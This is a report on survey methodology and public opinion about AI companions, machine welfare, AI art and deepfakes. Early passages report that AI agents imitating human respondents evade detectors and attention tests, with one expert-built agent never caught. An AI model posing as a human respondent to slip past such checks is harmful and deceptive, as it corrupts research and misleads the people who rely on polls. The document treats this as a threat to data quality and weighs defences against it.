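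Other estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for people who had AI help with at least one written answer. In the summer of 2025 they found signs of this in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. They had only 250 participants in all, and no way to confirm who had really used AI.
- A preprint that Prolific funded found likely machine-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. As Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports, the flagged answers were so poor that the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detector.

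All three studies found a far higher share of machine answers on MTurk than on Prolific, so the choice of platform matters a great deal, whatever the exact share. MTurk is also becoming less of an option, since it announced that it would take no new customers after July 2026.

Detection may not stay ahead of AI agents for long. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that text detectors easily catch simple uses of AI but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole respondent. Patterns in the agents' behavior across a survey were more revealing than their prose. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an expert who knew all the tests built an agent that the tests never caught. It cost $6.23 to run per survey, and the survey paid $1. That loss would deter someone who cheats for money, but not a company or campaign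 that wanted to shift a poll on AI regulation.

Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. The overall average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspect responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference from the in-person group was small enough to be due to chance. Without the removal, MTurk workers would have seemed much more accepting of the practice than other people.

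Those ratings may also mean that some of those who failed were humans who used AI and honestly thought it acceptable. If so, deleting their answers removes machine-written text but also excludes people with a real opinion on the question, more of them from one side than the other.

### How far a few machine answers can move a result

Imagine a survey in which 40% of answers favour legal protection for AI systems. Suppose that machines produced 10% of the answers, and that 70% of those machine answers favour protection. Out of 1,000 answers, 400 are in favour, and 70 of these came from machines. That leaves 330 in favour among 900 people, so human support is about 37%. In general:

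human support = (observed support − machine share × machine support) / (1 − machine share)

A three-point error from machine answers is about as large as the margin of error for a random sample of 1,000 people, but a larger sample reduces only the margin of error. If machines produced 40% of the answers, human support would be 20%, half of what the survey showed.

The calculation needs an estimate of how the machines answered. A developer without one can still work out the lowest and highest possible levels of human support. If 10% of the answers came from machines and 40% of all answers were in favour, human support is between 33% (if every machine answer was in favour) and 44% (if none was). A developer that can't narrow this range should report it.

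People who answer without reading the questions may distort a survey more than AI does. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of four similarly absurd questions. Only about 1% of the written answers looked AI-written, though subtler ones may have gone undetected, and AI agents have improved a lot since then.

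Bogus respondents tend to say yes to everything. This is a problem for research on machine welfare, where few people hold some of the positions being studied and a handful of false yeses can make a rare view look established. Mercer's trap questions removed most of the yes-sayers. Matching respondents to a national voter file raised the share of yes-sayers from 7% to 12%, because it excluded people who refused to give a name and address, most of whom were genuine. Researchers studying attitudes to AI have an extra reason to keep these people, since those who guard their privacy may well have distinctive views on technology.

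An openly shared survey link offers the least protection against machine answers. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a September 2025 survey whose researchers expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

### Who is on the panel

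Prolific did well on every measure of machine-made answers, and researchers often use it to study attitudes to AI. But a panel of real people can still differ from the public. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*) gave the AIMS survey on the moral standing of AI to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option and to a national sample of 1,099. The Prolific group showed less moral concern for AI, averaging 2.51 on the survey's index against 2.94 in the national sample. Of the Prolific group, 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% nationally.

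The Prolific members were also more likely to have had a conversation with a robot or AI (64%, against 29% in the national sample). This difference should have raised Prolific's average moral concern, because people with more exposure to AI tended to show more concern. Age, politics, exposure and the other characteristics in the analysis together explained just 4.3% of the gap in moral concern, so a developer could not have corrected the Prolific results by adjusting for them.

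It is less clear which group was closer to the truth. The national sample also came from commercial panels, through the polling company Ipsos and others, so it was not a random sample. It scored higher on all six indices the researchers compared, including both moral concern for AI and fear of it. Some of that could be the kind of yes-saying Mercer found in opt-in surveys.

Choosing home addresses at random keeps people from signing themselves up for a survey. Pew Research Center recruits this way and first contacts people by post, its vice president Courtney Kennedy explains in the centre's *Q&A* on threats to polling. Someone with five fake accounts on opt-in panels could in theory make $30,000 a month, while a member of Pew's panel who had a chatbot answer everything would make about $22. Pew's members can still cheat, but they have little to gain, and none of them can answer hundreds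 of times.

Random samples suffer because most of the people selected don't take part. For a survey of 3,488 Americans in July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) reported a cumulative response rate of 3%, which accounts for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Weighting can correct for a shortage of young people or people without degrees, but not easily for a shortage of people who distrust both surveys and technology companies. Pew also interviewed 126 respondents by telephone, which helps include people who would not answer online.

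### When an AI asks the questions

A fixed survey can record that someone opposes AI companions, but not why. An interviewer can ask why, but human interviewers are expensive, so organisations have begun to use AI interviewers instead.

In April 2026 the polling company YouGov used an AI system to interview 1,184 American adults about AI. The system first asked what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies, then adapted its questions to their replies, with a maximum of 12. Some 63% talked about everyday uses of AI and 29% about work. Creativity and intellectual property came up least. Because people were not given a list of subjects, the results give some idea of what they raise on their own. But the results represent only people who chose to chat with an AI interviewer, as YouGov makes clear, and those who object most strongly to AI had an obvious reason to decline.

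The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds of discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, held through an AI-supported interface. A main finding is that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Anthropic has gone further by having Claude interview people about their use of AI, beginning with 1,250 professionals in December 2025. The company that trains the model therefore also supplies the interviewer, which is itself an example of the technology being discussed.

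People may well answer some questions differently when an AI interviews them. In a 1999 experiment by Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked for the ratings than when they answered on another computer or on paper. Today's AI interviewers converse far more naturally. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites evidence that more conversational chatbots got people to reveal more about themselves, but also to give slightly more of the answers they think they ought to give.

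The best evidence on whether an AI interviewer changes people's opinions comes from a randomised trial about immigration and tariffs rather than AI. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe et al., 2025) assigned 2,243 American adults to five versions of a survey. Some people answered only multiple-choice questions. Others also got a standard request to explain their answer or talked with an AI that could ask up to three follow-up questions. Near the end, the researchers repeated the multiple-choice questions for most of the groups and measured whether people's answers had moved towards or away from the middle of the scale.

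Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* found that AI interviews produced longer and more specific reasons, and that people liked them about as much as the ordinary survey. But people who first chose an answer and then explained it to the AI became slightly more polarised. The AI was instructed not to ask leading questions, so defending an answer may have been enough to strengthen people's views. None of the study's five groups spoke to a human interviewer, and a patient one might have had the same effect.

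No trial of this kind on opinions about AI appears to have been published. YouGov and the Collective Intelligence Project report no test of whether their systems changed the answers. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an AI interviewer as polite and impartial, but people can find an interviewer impartial and still give the answers they think are expected. Until someone runs such a trial, AI interviews are safer for learning which reasons people give than for measuring how many people hold a view.

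### What a sound collection would include

No single source is good at everything, so a developer needs to combine them and give each a limited job.

1. **A random sample for the percentages.** Choose people from a list of addresses and let them answer by post or telephone as well as online. Use an opt-in panel to try out the wording of questions, and web text to find arguments that the questionnaire has missed.
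2. **Detection tests with known error rates.** Try the tests on people in a room first, and change them between surveys so that nobody can build an agent to pass them. Record typing and pasting, with the respondents' consent.
3. **A plain request not to use AI.** In the study by Xu and Malkin, this was enough to eliminate signs of AI use among 50 participants on Prolific. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk lowered the quality of the answers.
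4. **The moral question before any conversation.** Ask it in fixed words, then ask for reasons, then ask it again. The first answer is the one to count, and the difference between the two measures what the interview did.
5. **A trial of the interviewer.** Assign some respondents by chance to a human, some to an AI and some to a written follow-up question. Use AI models from more than one company, and have an organisation other than the developer run the interviews.
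6. **Questions about exposure.** Ask which AI systems people have used, for what, and whether they have discussed this particular question with one. A person can type every word of an answer and still have got the opinion from a chatbot.
7. **Results with and without the suspect answers.** Publish both, along with the range that human support could fall in if the detection tests missed some machines. If the majority changes sides within that range, the survey hasn't settled what people think.

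## What people say about AI companions and machine welfare

Pollsters have asked the public many questions about AI companions and machine welfare, mostly through online panels. Their results can look contradictory. Depending on the survey, the share of younger American adults who use AI for company is either more than a third or 1%. The share of Americans who would support a ban on developing sentient AI (AI that could have experiences that feel good or bad to it) is either two thirds or less than a third. Differences in the questions explain much of this. Some questions are about what people do and others are about what they approve of or would allow others to do, so a developer can't use the answer to one as the answer to another.

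### How many people use AI for company

In May 2026 YouGov surveyed 4,031 adult American internet users online for Elon University. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) classed 27% of them as companion users. These respondents used chatbots at least occasionally and had used one in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. The purposes included romantic chat and companionship when lonely, but also personal advice and amusement, so a person could count as a companion user without seeking romance or companionship from a chatbot.

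The survey's other results describe only the 1,000 people who qualified. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a fuller report on the same survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, quotes one who called AI "my best friend" and another who wrote, "I don't have a relationship with AI and I don't want one." Of the 1,000, 31% considered AI a friend, or about 8% of adult internet users, while 53% did not and 15% said it was more complicated. About 9% had used AI for romantic chat, or between 2% and 3% of internet users.

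In the group, 24% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot if they no longer could, and 36% said they wouldn't miss it at all. Among the heaviest users of AI, 44% would miss it a lot, compared with 6% of the lightest users. Heavy use may deepen attachment, or people who are already attached may use AI more. Still, 59% of the group chose a conversation with friends or family over one with AI, which 11% chose.

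In a survey of 2,000 Americans under 40 by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, only 1% said they had an AI companion, and 7% were open to a romantic partnership with AI, according to Gizmodo. In the Elon survey, by contrast, 36% of adults under 30 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 counted as companion users. YouGov was involved in both surveys, so the choice of panel probably doesn't explain the gap. More likely, people who confide in ChatGPT don't think of themselves as having a companion. A developer that wants to consult "companion users" has to decide which of these groups it means, because the Elon group is many times larger and probably much less attached.

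### What people accept for themselves and for others

People can use AI for company without approving of it. In the Elon group, 35% said AI sometimes agreed with them too much, and a majority expected it to increase isolation and loneliness.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked about approval more directly in its worldwide discussions. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 54% of respondents find AI companions acceptable for lonely people, but only 17% find AI romantic partners acceptable, and 11% would personally consider a romantic relationship with an AI. Agnew, the project's research director, describes the 17% as "nearly 1 in 5", although it is closer to one in six. She adds that the 11% would consider such a relationship if AI became advanced enough, so the figure doesn't measure interest in today's chatbots.

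At least a third of those who accept AI romance, then, would not consider it for themselves. Similar tolerance may explain the 54%. A question about lonely people gives a sympathetic reason for using a companion, and a respondent can accept that reason while still thinking that a life spent talking to software is a poor one. It would be a mistake to train a model to recommend companions because of that figure, which better supports training it not to scold adults for having one.

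People are much stricter about children's use. Although 81% see AI as a valuable educational tool for children, 87% fear emotional dependency and 73% support actively discouraging attachment. Parents were less strict about children's use than other adults, and were more likely to use AI companions (54.5% against 42.2%). They may be more relaxed because they are more familiar with companions, or because they are thinking of a particular child instead of children in general.

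CIP describes its samples as representative of the globe, but 67% of respondents use AI for emotional support at least monthly. That seems high for the general public, even allowing for differences between countries. In the United States, about half of adults never use a chatbot. If the samples contain too many AI users, real acceptance could be lower than reported.

A global average also hides large differences between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey by Ipsos and Google in which 52% of respondents worldwide felt some excitement about using AI for companionship. More than 20% were "extremely excited" in Nigeria, India and the United Arab Emirates, while 36% of Americans and 34% of Canadians were not excited at all. A single model aligned with the world average would represent neither group, though excitement is a poor measure of moral approval.

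Attitudes to AI romance also vary by age. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six major economies. Almost half of young adults expected AI romantic companionship to make people happier over the next decade, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over. Yet in a survey by the company Vantage Point, described by Gizmodo, younger people were also far more likely than older ones to say that "dating" a chatbot while in a human relationship is cheating, and 66% of them called it infidelity. In another poll, by the Kinsey Institute and DatingAdvice.com, 61% of all adults said that sexting or forming a romantic connection with a chatbot is cheating.

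These views are compatible. A relationship with a chatbot can be a betrayal only if it matters, and people who expect chatbots to provide real emotional support have more reason to think it matters. So a model that learned only that young adults are "positive about AI romance" could give bad advice to a young person who has just discovered a partner's conversations with a chatbot.

None of these results shows what people would forbid by law, because someone can call a chatbot romance cheating and still think the state should not prevent it.

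### People who don't use companions

The views of people who avoid AI companions are especially useful here, because no companion has had the chance to persuade them. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) gives little evidence that they disapprove. Pew surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and 51% said they never use chatbots. Of these non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% gave concern about personal information, and only 3% gave fear of other people's judgement. However, a moral objection was not among the five reasons Pew offered.

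Kollig and Fiesler (2026), in *If it helps then it doesn't matter*, asked 163 English-speaking people who did not use companion chatbots to finish a story that opens with a socially vulnerable person talking to one. The participants had no interest in the technology, resisted it, or had become disenchanted with it. Most still imagined a good or neutral outcome for the character. They doubted that a chatbot could be human enough to provide true companionship, but they focused on what the character needed and whether the chatbot could help.

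The 163 participants were volunteers who don't represent the public, and a story about a lonely person whom the writer wishes well invites a happy ending. The study therefore can't be used to estimate what percentage of the public accepts AI companionship. But it does suggest why someone might reject AI companionship for themselves and tolerate it for others, as many of CIP's respondents appear to do. This tolerance doesn't depend on having used a companion, though the participants may well have used ordinary chatbots or read AI-written articles, so they were not entirely free of AI influence.

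### Opinion on machine welfare since 2021

Developers have a baseline for public views on machine welfare, but they mostly lack one for AI companionship. In November and December 2021, the Sentience Institute, which studies how far people extend moral concern, ran the first wave of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey with 1,232 American adults, balanced to match the census. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) found that 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, and 48% agreed that sentient AIs belong in the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count morally.

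Researchers therefore did record some public opinion on this issue before chatbots spread, so the premise that no such record exists is partly false. This record is limited because most of the questions were about imagined machines. But the researchers also asked how much moral concern people felt for particular kinds of AI, including personal assistants, companion robots and "complex language algorithms", so the baseline covers a forerunner of today's chatbots.

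The 75% who agreed include people who chose "somewhat agree", and the percentage excludes those who ticked "No opinion". The other options were six levels of agreement and disagreement, with no neutral point. If 20% of people had ticked "No opinion", for example, the share of all respondents who agreed would be 60%. Alongside this support for respect, most respondents endorsed the subservience of AI to humans, and they gave animals and the environment more moral consideration than sentient AIs.

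Even in 2021, people who read or watched more about AI, whether science fiction, news or academic papers, gave it greater moral consideration on five of the six measures. Owning a robot or an AI device did not predict how much consideration people gave. Humans had written nearly all of the material, so any influence came more from ideas about AI than from AI's own output. People who already sympathised with robots may also have sought out stories about them.

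The institute repeated the survey with 1,169 adults in April and May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 measures with 2021 and found a statistically significant change in only nine. People saw AI as more threatening, thought existing systems had more mental capacity (particularly for analytical thinking) and reported more exposure to stories and news about AI. They were also more concerned for animal-like companion robots and thought sentient AI was more likely within 100 years.

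Views on how to treat sentient AI hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, even though *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which analyses data from both years, reports a significant rise in moral concern for AI. Support for giving sentient AI legal rights went from 37.2% to 37.7%. Agreement that it deserves respect fell to 71%, but the fall was not statistically significant. The share of people who thought that some AI was already sentient was 18.8% in 2023, which was also not a significant change.

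This is good evidence that ChatGPT's arrival did not overturn American opinion on machine welfare within a few months, but weaker evidence that chatbots have no effect on it. With about 1,200 people in each wave, the survey could easily miss a change of three or four percentage points, especially since the researchers applied a stricter test to account for their 93 comparisons. Each wave also questioned different people, so the survey could have missed opposite changes that cancelled out, with chatbots making some users more sympathetic to AI and others less so.

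In the next wave, from late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found that 17% of the national sample believed sentient AI already existed, 45% believed it did not and 38% were unsure. Among the Prolific members who took the same survey, 11% said it existed and 64% said it did not. In the national sample, 48% reported none of the listed experiences with AI or robots, such as having a conversation with one, even though ChatGPT had been available for two years.

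Support for a ban on developing sentient AI did rise across the three waves, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. People may support such a ban because they fear sentient AI, want to prevent its suffering, or find the idea distasteful, so the rise does not by itself show growing concern for machines. The institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions both but gives no results.

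### AI researchers and the public

Developers could more easily choose which views to align a model with if experts and the public agreed about machine minds. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) report a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 American adults. They asked both groups the same questions about "subjective experience", which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling.

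Some respondents estimated how likely it was that AI had such experience at given dates. These are the median answers:

| Date | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey, 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

The two groups' forecasts were similar overall, but the public thought it more likely that AI would never have experiences, giving this a median chance of 25%, compared with 10% among researchers. A minority in each group thought it fairly likely that AI already had experiences, which raised the average estimates for 2024 well above the medians, to 12% among researchers and 16% among the public.

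Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among researchers. Compared with the estimates for 2024, these figures imply that the typical respondent in either group thought existing systems fell far short of the threshold. Some philosophers set a much lower threshold, arguing that a realistic possibility of experience is enough to justify precautions. Most of the public seems to want more than that, though individual answers varied widely.

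Respondents then considered an AI they were confident had experiences. Large majorities of both the public and researchers thought it should have responsibilities, such as being accountable for its actions and treating others well. More people agreed than disagreed that it should have some protections, including respect, legal protection and care like that given to pets. Support was lowest for autonomy, for civil and political rights such as voting, and for "computing rights" such as access to energy and updates, though 49% of the public and 35% of researchers supported computing rights. Both groups were divided on whether such an AI's welfare should be protected for its own sake, and support for protecting AI was much lower than for protecting animals.

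The public and researchers disagreed most over whether to build such systems at all. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience and 31% disagreed. Among researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. A developer that consulted only its technical staff would probably get a more permissive answer than its users would give.

### How wording changes the answer

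Pollsters can get very different levels of sympathy for machines by changing a few words:

| What people judged | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 71% agree | AIMS, 2023 |
| AIs deserve respect | 56% agree | AIMS supplement, 2023 |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 38% agree | AIMS, 2023 |
| AIs should have legal rights | 27% agree | AIMS supplement, 2023 |
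| Sentient AI exists now | 17% say yes | AIMS, 2024 |
| An AI has truly understood one's emotions or seemed conscious | 36% say yes | CIP, 2025 |

Support was 15 points lower for respect and 11 points lower for rights when the word "sentient" was left out. The two versions came from separate surveys, so the word may not account for the whole difference. The main survey had a clear moral framing, while the supplement of 1,099 adults began with the risks and safety of AI (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). Someone who has just answered questions about human extinction may feel less generous towards robots. To isolate the effect of the word, the institute would have to assign the two versions randomly within a single survey.

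Support depended more on whether the question was about respect or rights than on whether it described the AI as sentient. Respect requires little of people, and they can have several reasons for it. Of those with an opinion, 56% thought that AIs deserve respect even when the question didn't mention sentience, yet fewer than one in five believed that any AI was already sentient. Many of them must therefore have had reasons other than a belief that machines have feelings to hurt. They may think that rudeness to a chatbot is bad for one's character, or that people should take care of useful things. A legal right would impose duties on other people, and most respondents resisted it even for an AI that could feel.

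Respondents who are asked about an imagined sentient AI also have to treat the hardest issue, whether the AI feels anything, as settled. A user who asks about "this chatbot" has to decide whether it feels anything, and then what follows if it might. The AIMS supplement came a little closer to this situation with statements that began "If a large language model develops the capacity to suffer", but respondents still had to suppose the suffering, so their agreement doesn't show that they are concerned for ChatGPT.

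CIP's 36% has the opposite problem, because the question was too easy to say yes to. It covers anyone who has ever felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. A person could say yes because a chatbot once gave perceptive advice about a quarrel, without believing that it was conscious. CIP nevertheless summarises the result as one in three people believing that their AI might be conscious. Some respondents took an AI's output as evidence about its mind. Agnew reports that they got the impression from, for example, a slow change in the AI's tone or its statement that it understood human feelings.

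The same respondents also judged what would convince them that an AI was conscious. Spontaneous questions that suggested curiosity would be at least somewhat convincing to 58%, learning and adapting over time to 54%, and statements of empathy to only 37%. Agnew points out that leading models already do most of these things. If people apply these standards consistently, their beliefs about AI consciousness could change considerably as they become more familiar with the models, even if their moral principles stay the same.

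Survey results differ most on questions about bans. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 66% supported a ban, while in Dreksler and colleagues' survey of the public from the same year, only 31% agreed with an outright government ban on AI with subjective experience and 41% disagreed. Part of the gap arises because Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral answer and AIMS did not. Excluding people who took neither side raises support in their survey to about 43%, still far below 66%. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the samples, the terms used, or the other questions in each survey. Neither number should be given to a model as "what the public thinks about banning sentient AI".

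Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Dreksler and colleagues asked some people for the year by which AI was 50% likely to have experiences, and the median answer was 2050. These respondents could not answer "never", although the typical member of the public thought there was a one in four chance that AI would never have experiences.

### Which views could guide a model

A view is a reasonable guide for a model if it lasts for several years and holds across different question wordings and samples. Few of the views above have met all these conditions, often because nobody has repeated the question.

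The most dependable finding is that Americans would want an AI that could feel to be treated decently, but not to have the standing of a citizen. Support for respect and for legal rights changed little between 2021 and 2023, and Dreksler and colleagues found the same ordering in 2024 using different terms. A model could be trained to describe this as the prevailing American view, but it would have to include the condition that the AI can feel. Telling a user that "most people think AI deserves respect" would suggest that most people believe the chatbot has feelings.

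Beliefs about whether present systems are sentient are less useful, even though the share of people saying yes has stayed below one in five. More than a third of Americans were unsure in 2024, so many people could still be persuaded either way. In one trial, using a chatbot for a month changed people's beliefs about AI consciousness, and companies set rules for what their models say about it. Polls can help a developer learn how cautious the public wants it to be, but they cannot determine what its model should say about whether it is sentient, because that is a question of fact that majority opinion cannot settle.

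The two best-supported public views on AI companions are tolerance of their use by lonely adults and wariness about their use by children. CIP found majorities for both, and the stories that Kollig and Fiesler collected are consistent with the first. But no repeated survey like AIMS shows whether either view is lasting, so a developer should treat both as provisional and survey people again. Approval of AI romance varies too much by age and country to serve as a single target.

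These surveys offer only indirect help to a user who wonders whether it would be wrong to delete a companion. The closest statement in AIMS is that it is wrong to reprogram sentient AIs without their consent, which in 2021 drew less support than safeguards for sentient AIs in research. Unlike deletion, reprogramming might leave part of the companion intact, and the statement again assumes that the AI can feel. A developer that wants to know what people think about deleting a companion will have to ask them, preferably with one version of the question about a sentient AI and another about the app on their phone.

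## What people say about AI art, deepfakes and the automation of work

Questions about machine welfare usually require people to imagine a machine that can feel. Questions about AI art, deepfakes and automation require less imagination because AI-made songs, faked pictures and customer service chatbots are common. But polls on these topics are still hard to use. Pollsters tend to ask whether people would enjoy an AI painting, which reveals little about who they think made it. They also ask whether AI will reduce the number of jobs, which doesn't show whether people think it is wrong for employers to replace workers.

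### AI art and authorship

People may disagree about who the author of an AI picture is, whether the company that made the image generator needed artists' consent to train it on their work, whether the person who publishes the picture must disclose the use of AI, or whether the picture is worth less than one by a human. People can answer these four questions independently. A buyer might find an AI picture as good as any other and still think that the company stole from illustrators.

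When pollsters ask about AI art, they most often ask how much people value it. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked American adults how they would feel about a painting they really liked if they found out that AI had made it. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* reports that 49% would like the painting less and 48% would not change their views. For a song, 38% would like it less and 58% would not change their views. Pew put the two questions to different halves of a random sample of 5,023 people, and the gap between the answers is too large to be due to chance.

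The people who judged the painting were harsher about politics, and 71% would think less of a candidate who had used AI to write a speech they liked. Pew asked about a person in one case and an object in the other, so the difference doesn't show that they value speeches more than paintings. Voters expect a speech to express the candidate's own convictions, so learning that AI wrote it gives them a reason to doubt the candidate. The painting question didn't involve anyone claiming to have painted the picture. If Pew had asked about an artist who sold an AI picture as handmade, the result might well have been closer to 71%.

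A Morning Consult poll found less tolerance of AI music than Pew's. Only just over half of its 2,244 respondents were willing to listen to it, even from their favourite artist, according to Malay Mail (2025). But Pew asked its respondents to imagine that they had already heard the song and liked it, and someone who would refuse to play an AI song may not stop liking one they already enjoy.

Young adults dislike AI art the most. Among Americans under 30, 66% would like the painting less and 53% the song, compared with 36% and 26% of those aged 65 and over. In a survey of 1,007 adults by Angus Reid Forum USA, 55% preferred artists not to use AI in their creative work, as did 71% of Generation Z (people born from the late 1990s on). Younger Americans are also the most familiar with AI tools, so familiarity evidently hasn't been enough to make them like AI art. Pew also found that 54% of white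 adults would like the painting less, compared with 40% of Hispanic and 34% of Black adults.

None of these polls asked who the author is. Pew told people that AI "made" the painting, which leaves no room for the person who wrote the prompt and chose among the results. The best indirect evidence is about films. In April 2026 YouGov questioned 1,082 adult US citizens from its opt-in panel, and put each of 15 uses of AI in filmmaking to about 700 of them. These are some of the results in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026):

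| Use of AI in a film | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing all the actors | 14% | 71% |
| Making the whole film without human actors or writers | 23% | 57% |
| Writing the script | 33% | 50% |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human-written script | 36% | 44% |
| Composing the score | 36% | 47% |
| Generating visual effects | 63% | 22% |
| Translating subtitles | 65% | 22% |

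In one poll, 23% of people found an AI-generated film acceptable if no human wrote or acted in it, and 36% did if a human wrote the script. Human contribution seems to matter, but the poll doesn't show whether people would consider the scriptwriter the film's author. To find out, a developer would have to describe what the person did, such as typing one sentence or spending a week on revisions, and ask people whose work the result is.

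There is even less polling on consent to training. The closest result comes from an older Pew survey, which the Benton Institute's *Alec Tyson* summarises. 54% of Americans said that programs such as ChatGPT and DALL-E need to credit the sources they rely on, 14% said they don't, and about a third took neither side. Some respondents may have been thinking of links under a chatbot's answer rather than credit for pictures used in training.

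Credit is also a poor substitute for consent. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers interviewed 20 creative professionals and grouped what they wanted under consent, credit and compensation. Some wanted to be named or paid. Others feared that being credited would link them to poor AI pictures and damage their reputations. If a company had used the work of an illustrator with that fear without asking her, crediting her would make her worse off.

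People agree much more about disclosure. In the June 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 76% said it was extremely or very important to them to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by AI or by people. Only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 telephone poll of 1,397 randomly selected adults, found that 76% thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI. Neither question was specifically about art, and wanting to know whether AI made something is a weaker view than thinking that others have a duty to disclose it. Still, people who badly want to know but can't tell for themselves have an obvious reason to favour labels.

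Meng and colleagues recruited 17 Chinese digital painters in 2021, before image generators reached the public, and surveyed and interviewed them every year until 2025. The painters first resisted the generators, then put them to practical use, and eventually rethought the purpose of their own work. Some adopted the tools because of peer pressure, which the researchers call "reluctant adoption". The painters' concerns about copyright, authorship and insecure work persisted and grew stronger as the tools spread.

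Only 13 painters remained at the end of the study, and they can't represent artists in general. But the study followed the same people from before the technology was widespread, which none of the polls did. It suggests that an artist's use of an image generator is poor evidence that the artist approves of how a company built it. Other research that Meng and colleagues review also supports this, describing artists who adopted AI to survive in a more competitive market and clients who paid artists less because the work had become faster.

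Art is rarely the public's main worry about AI. Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. Only 1% of the 1,515 respondents mainly mentioned harm to creativity, and 4% mentioned education, art or artists. Yet when Pew asked the whole sample directly, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively. Artists object for more specific reasons, including the use of their work without permission and, in one study, the "soullessness" of AI pictures. A model trained only on poll results would reflect the public's mild distaste but miss most of the artists' arguments.

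### Deepfakes

Opinion on deepfakes is much less divided. YouGov's April 2026 survey also asked what publicly available AI tools should and should not be allowed to do, again with about 700 people answering each item:

| What the AI tool would do | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate sexually explicit content of children | 2% | 92% | 5% |
| Generate sexually explicit content of real adults without their consent | 4% | 88% | 8% |
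| Identify private individuals in images without their consent | 7% | 77% | 14% |
| Generate "undressed" images of real adults | 11% | 76% | 12% |
| Generate realistic images of public figures | 21% | 59% | 17% |

YouGov defined "undressed" as wearing underwear or a bikini, without nudity, so the 76% objected to images far milder than most people associate with the word "deepfake". Opposition to the explicit images is close to the highest that an online poll can measure, since even explicit content of children had 2% in favour. Opt-in panels include some people who click without reading, so some of the 4% who would allow explicit content of adults may have answered carelessly too.

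Women were more opposed than men to the milder images, with 87% of women and 65% of men saying they would not allow tools to make them. Another 17% of men didn't know. The gap was much smaller for explicit content, which 93% of women and 84% of men would not allow. Unlike the question about explicit content, the one about milder images didn't mention consent. Some men may have pictured someone who had agreed to it, and others may think a fake bikini picture does little harm. YouGov could test these explanations by adding "without their consent" to the milder question for half of the sample.

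Fewer people object to realistic images of public figures, probably because these range from forged confessions to cartoonists' jokes. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than four in five respondents wanted the federal government to regulate AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, with 38% favoring a ban on all of them and 45% favoring required disclosure. Another 11% wanted no regulation.

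Respondents to these polls weren't asked for their reasons, but two moral objections fit the results. One is deception, which a label addresses. Among people who explained to Pew why they rated AI's risks as high, 11% mainly said that it is hard to tell what is real, while 9% mentioned job loss. The other objection is that a fake can degrade the person in it, and a label does almost nothing about that.

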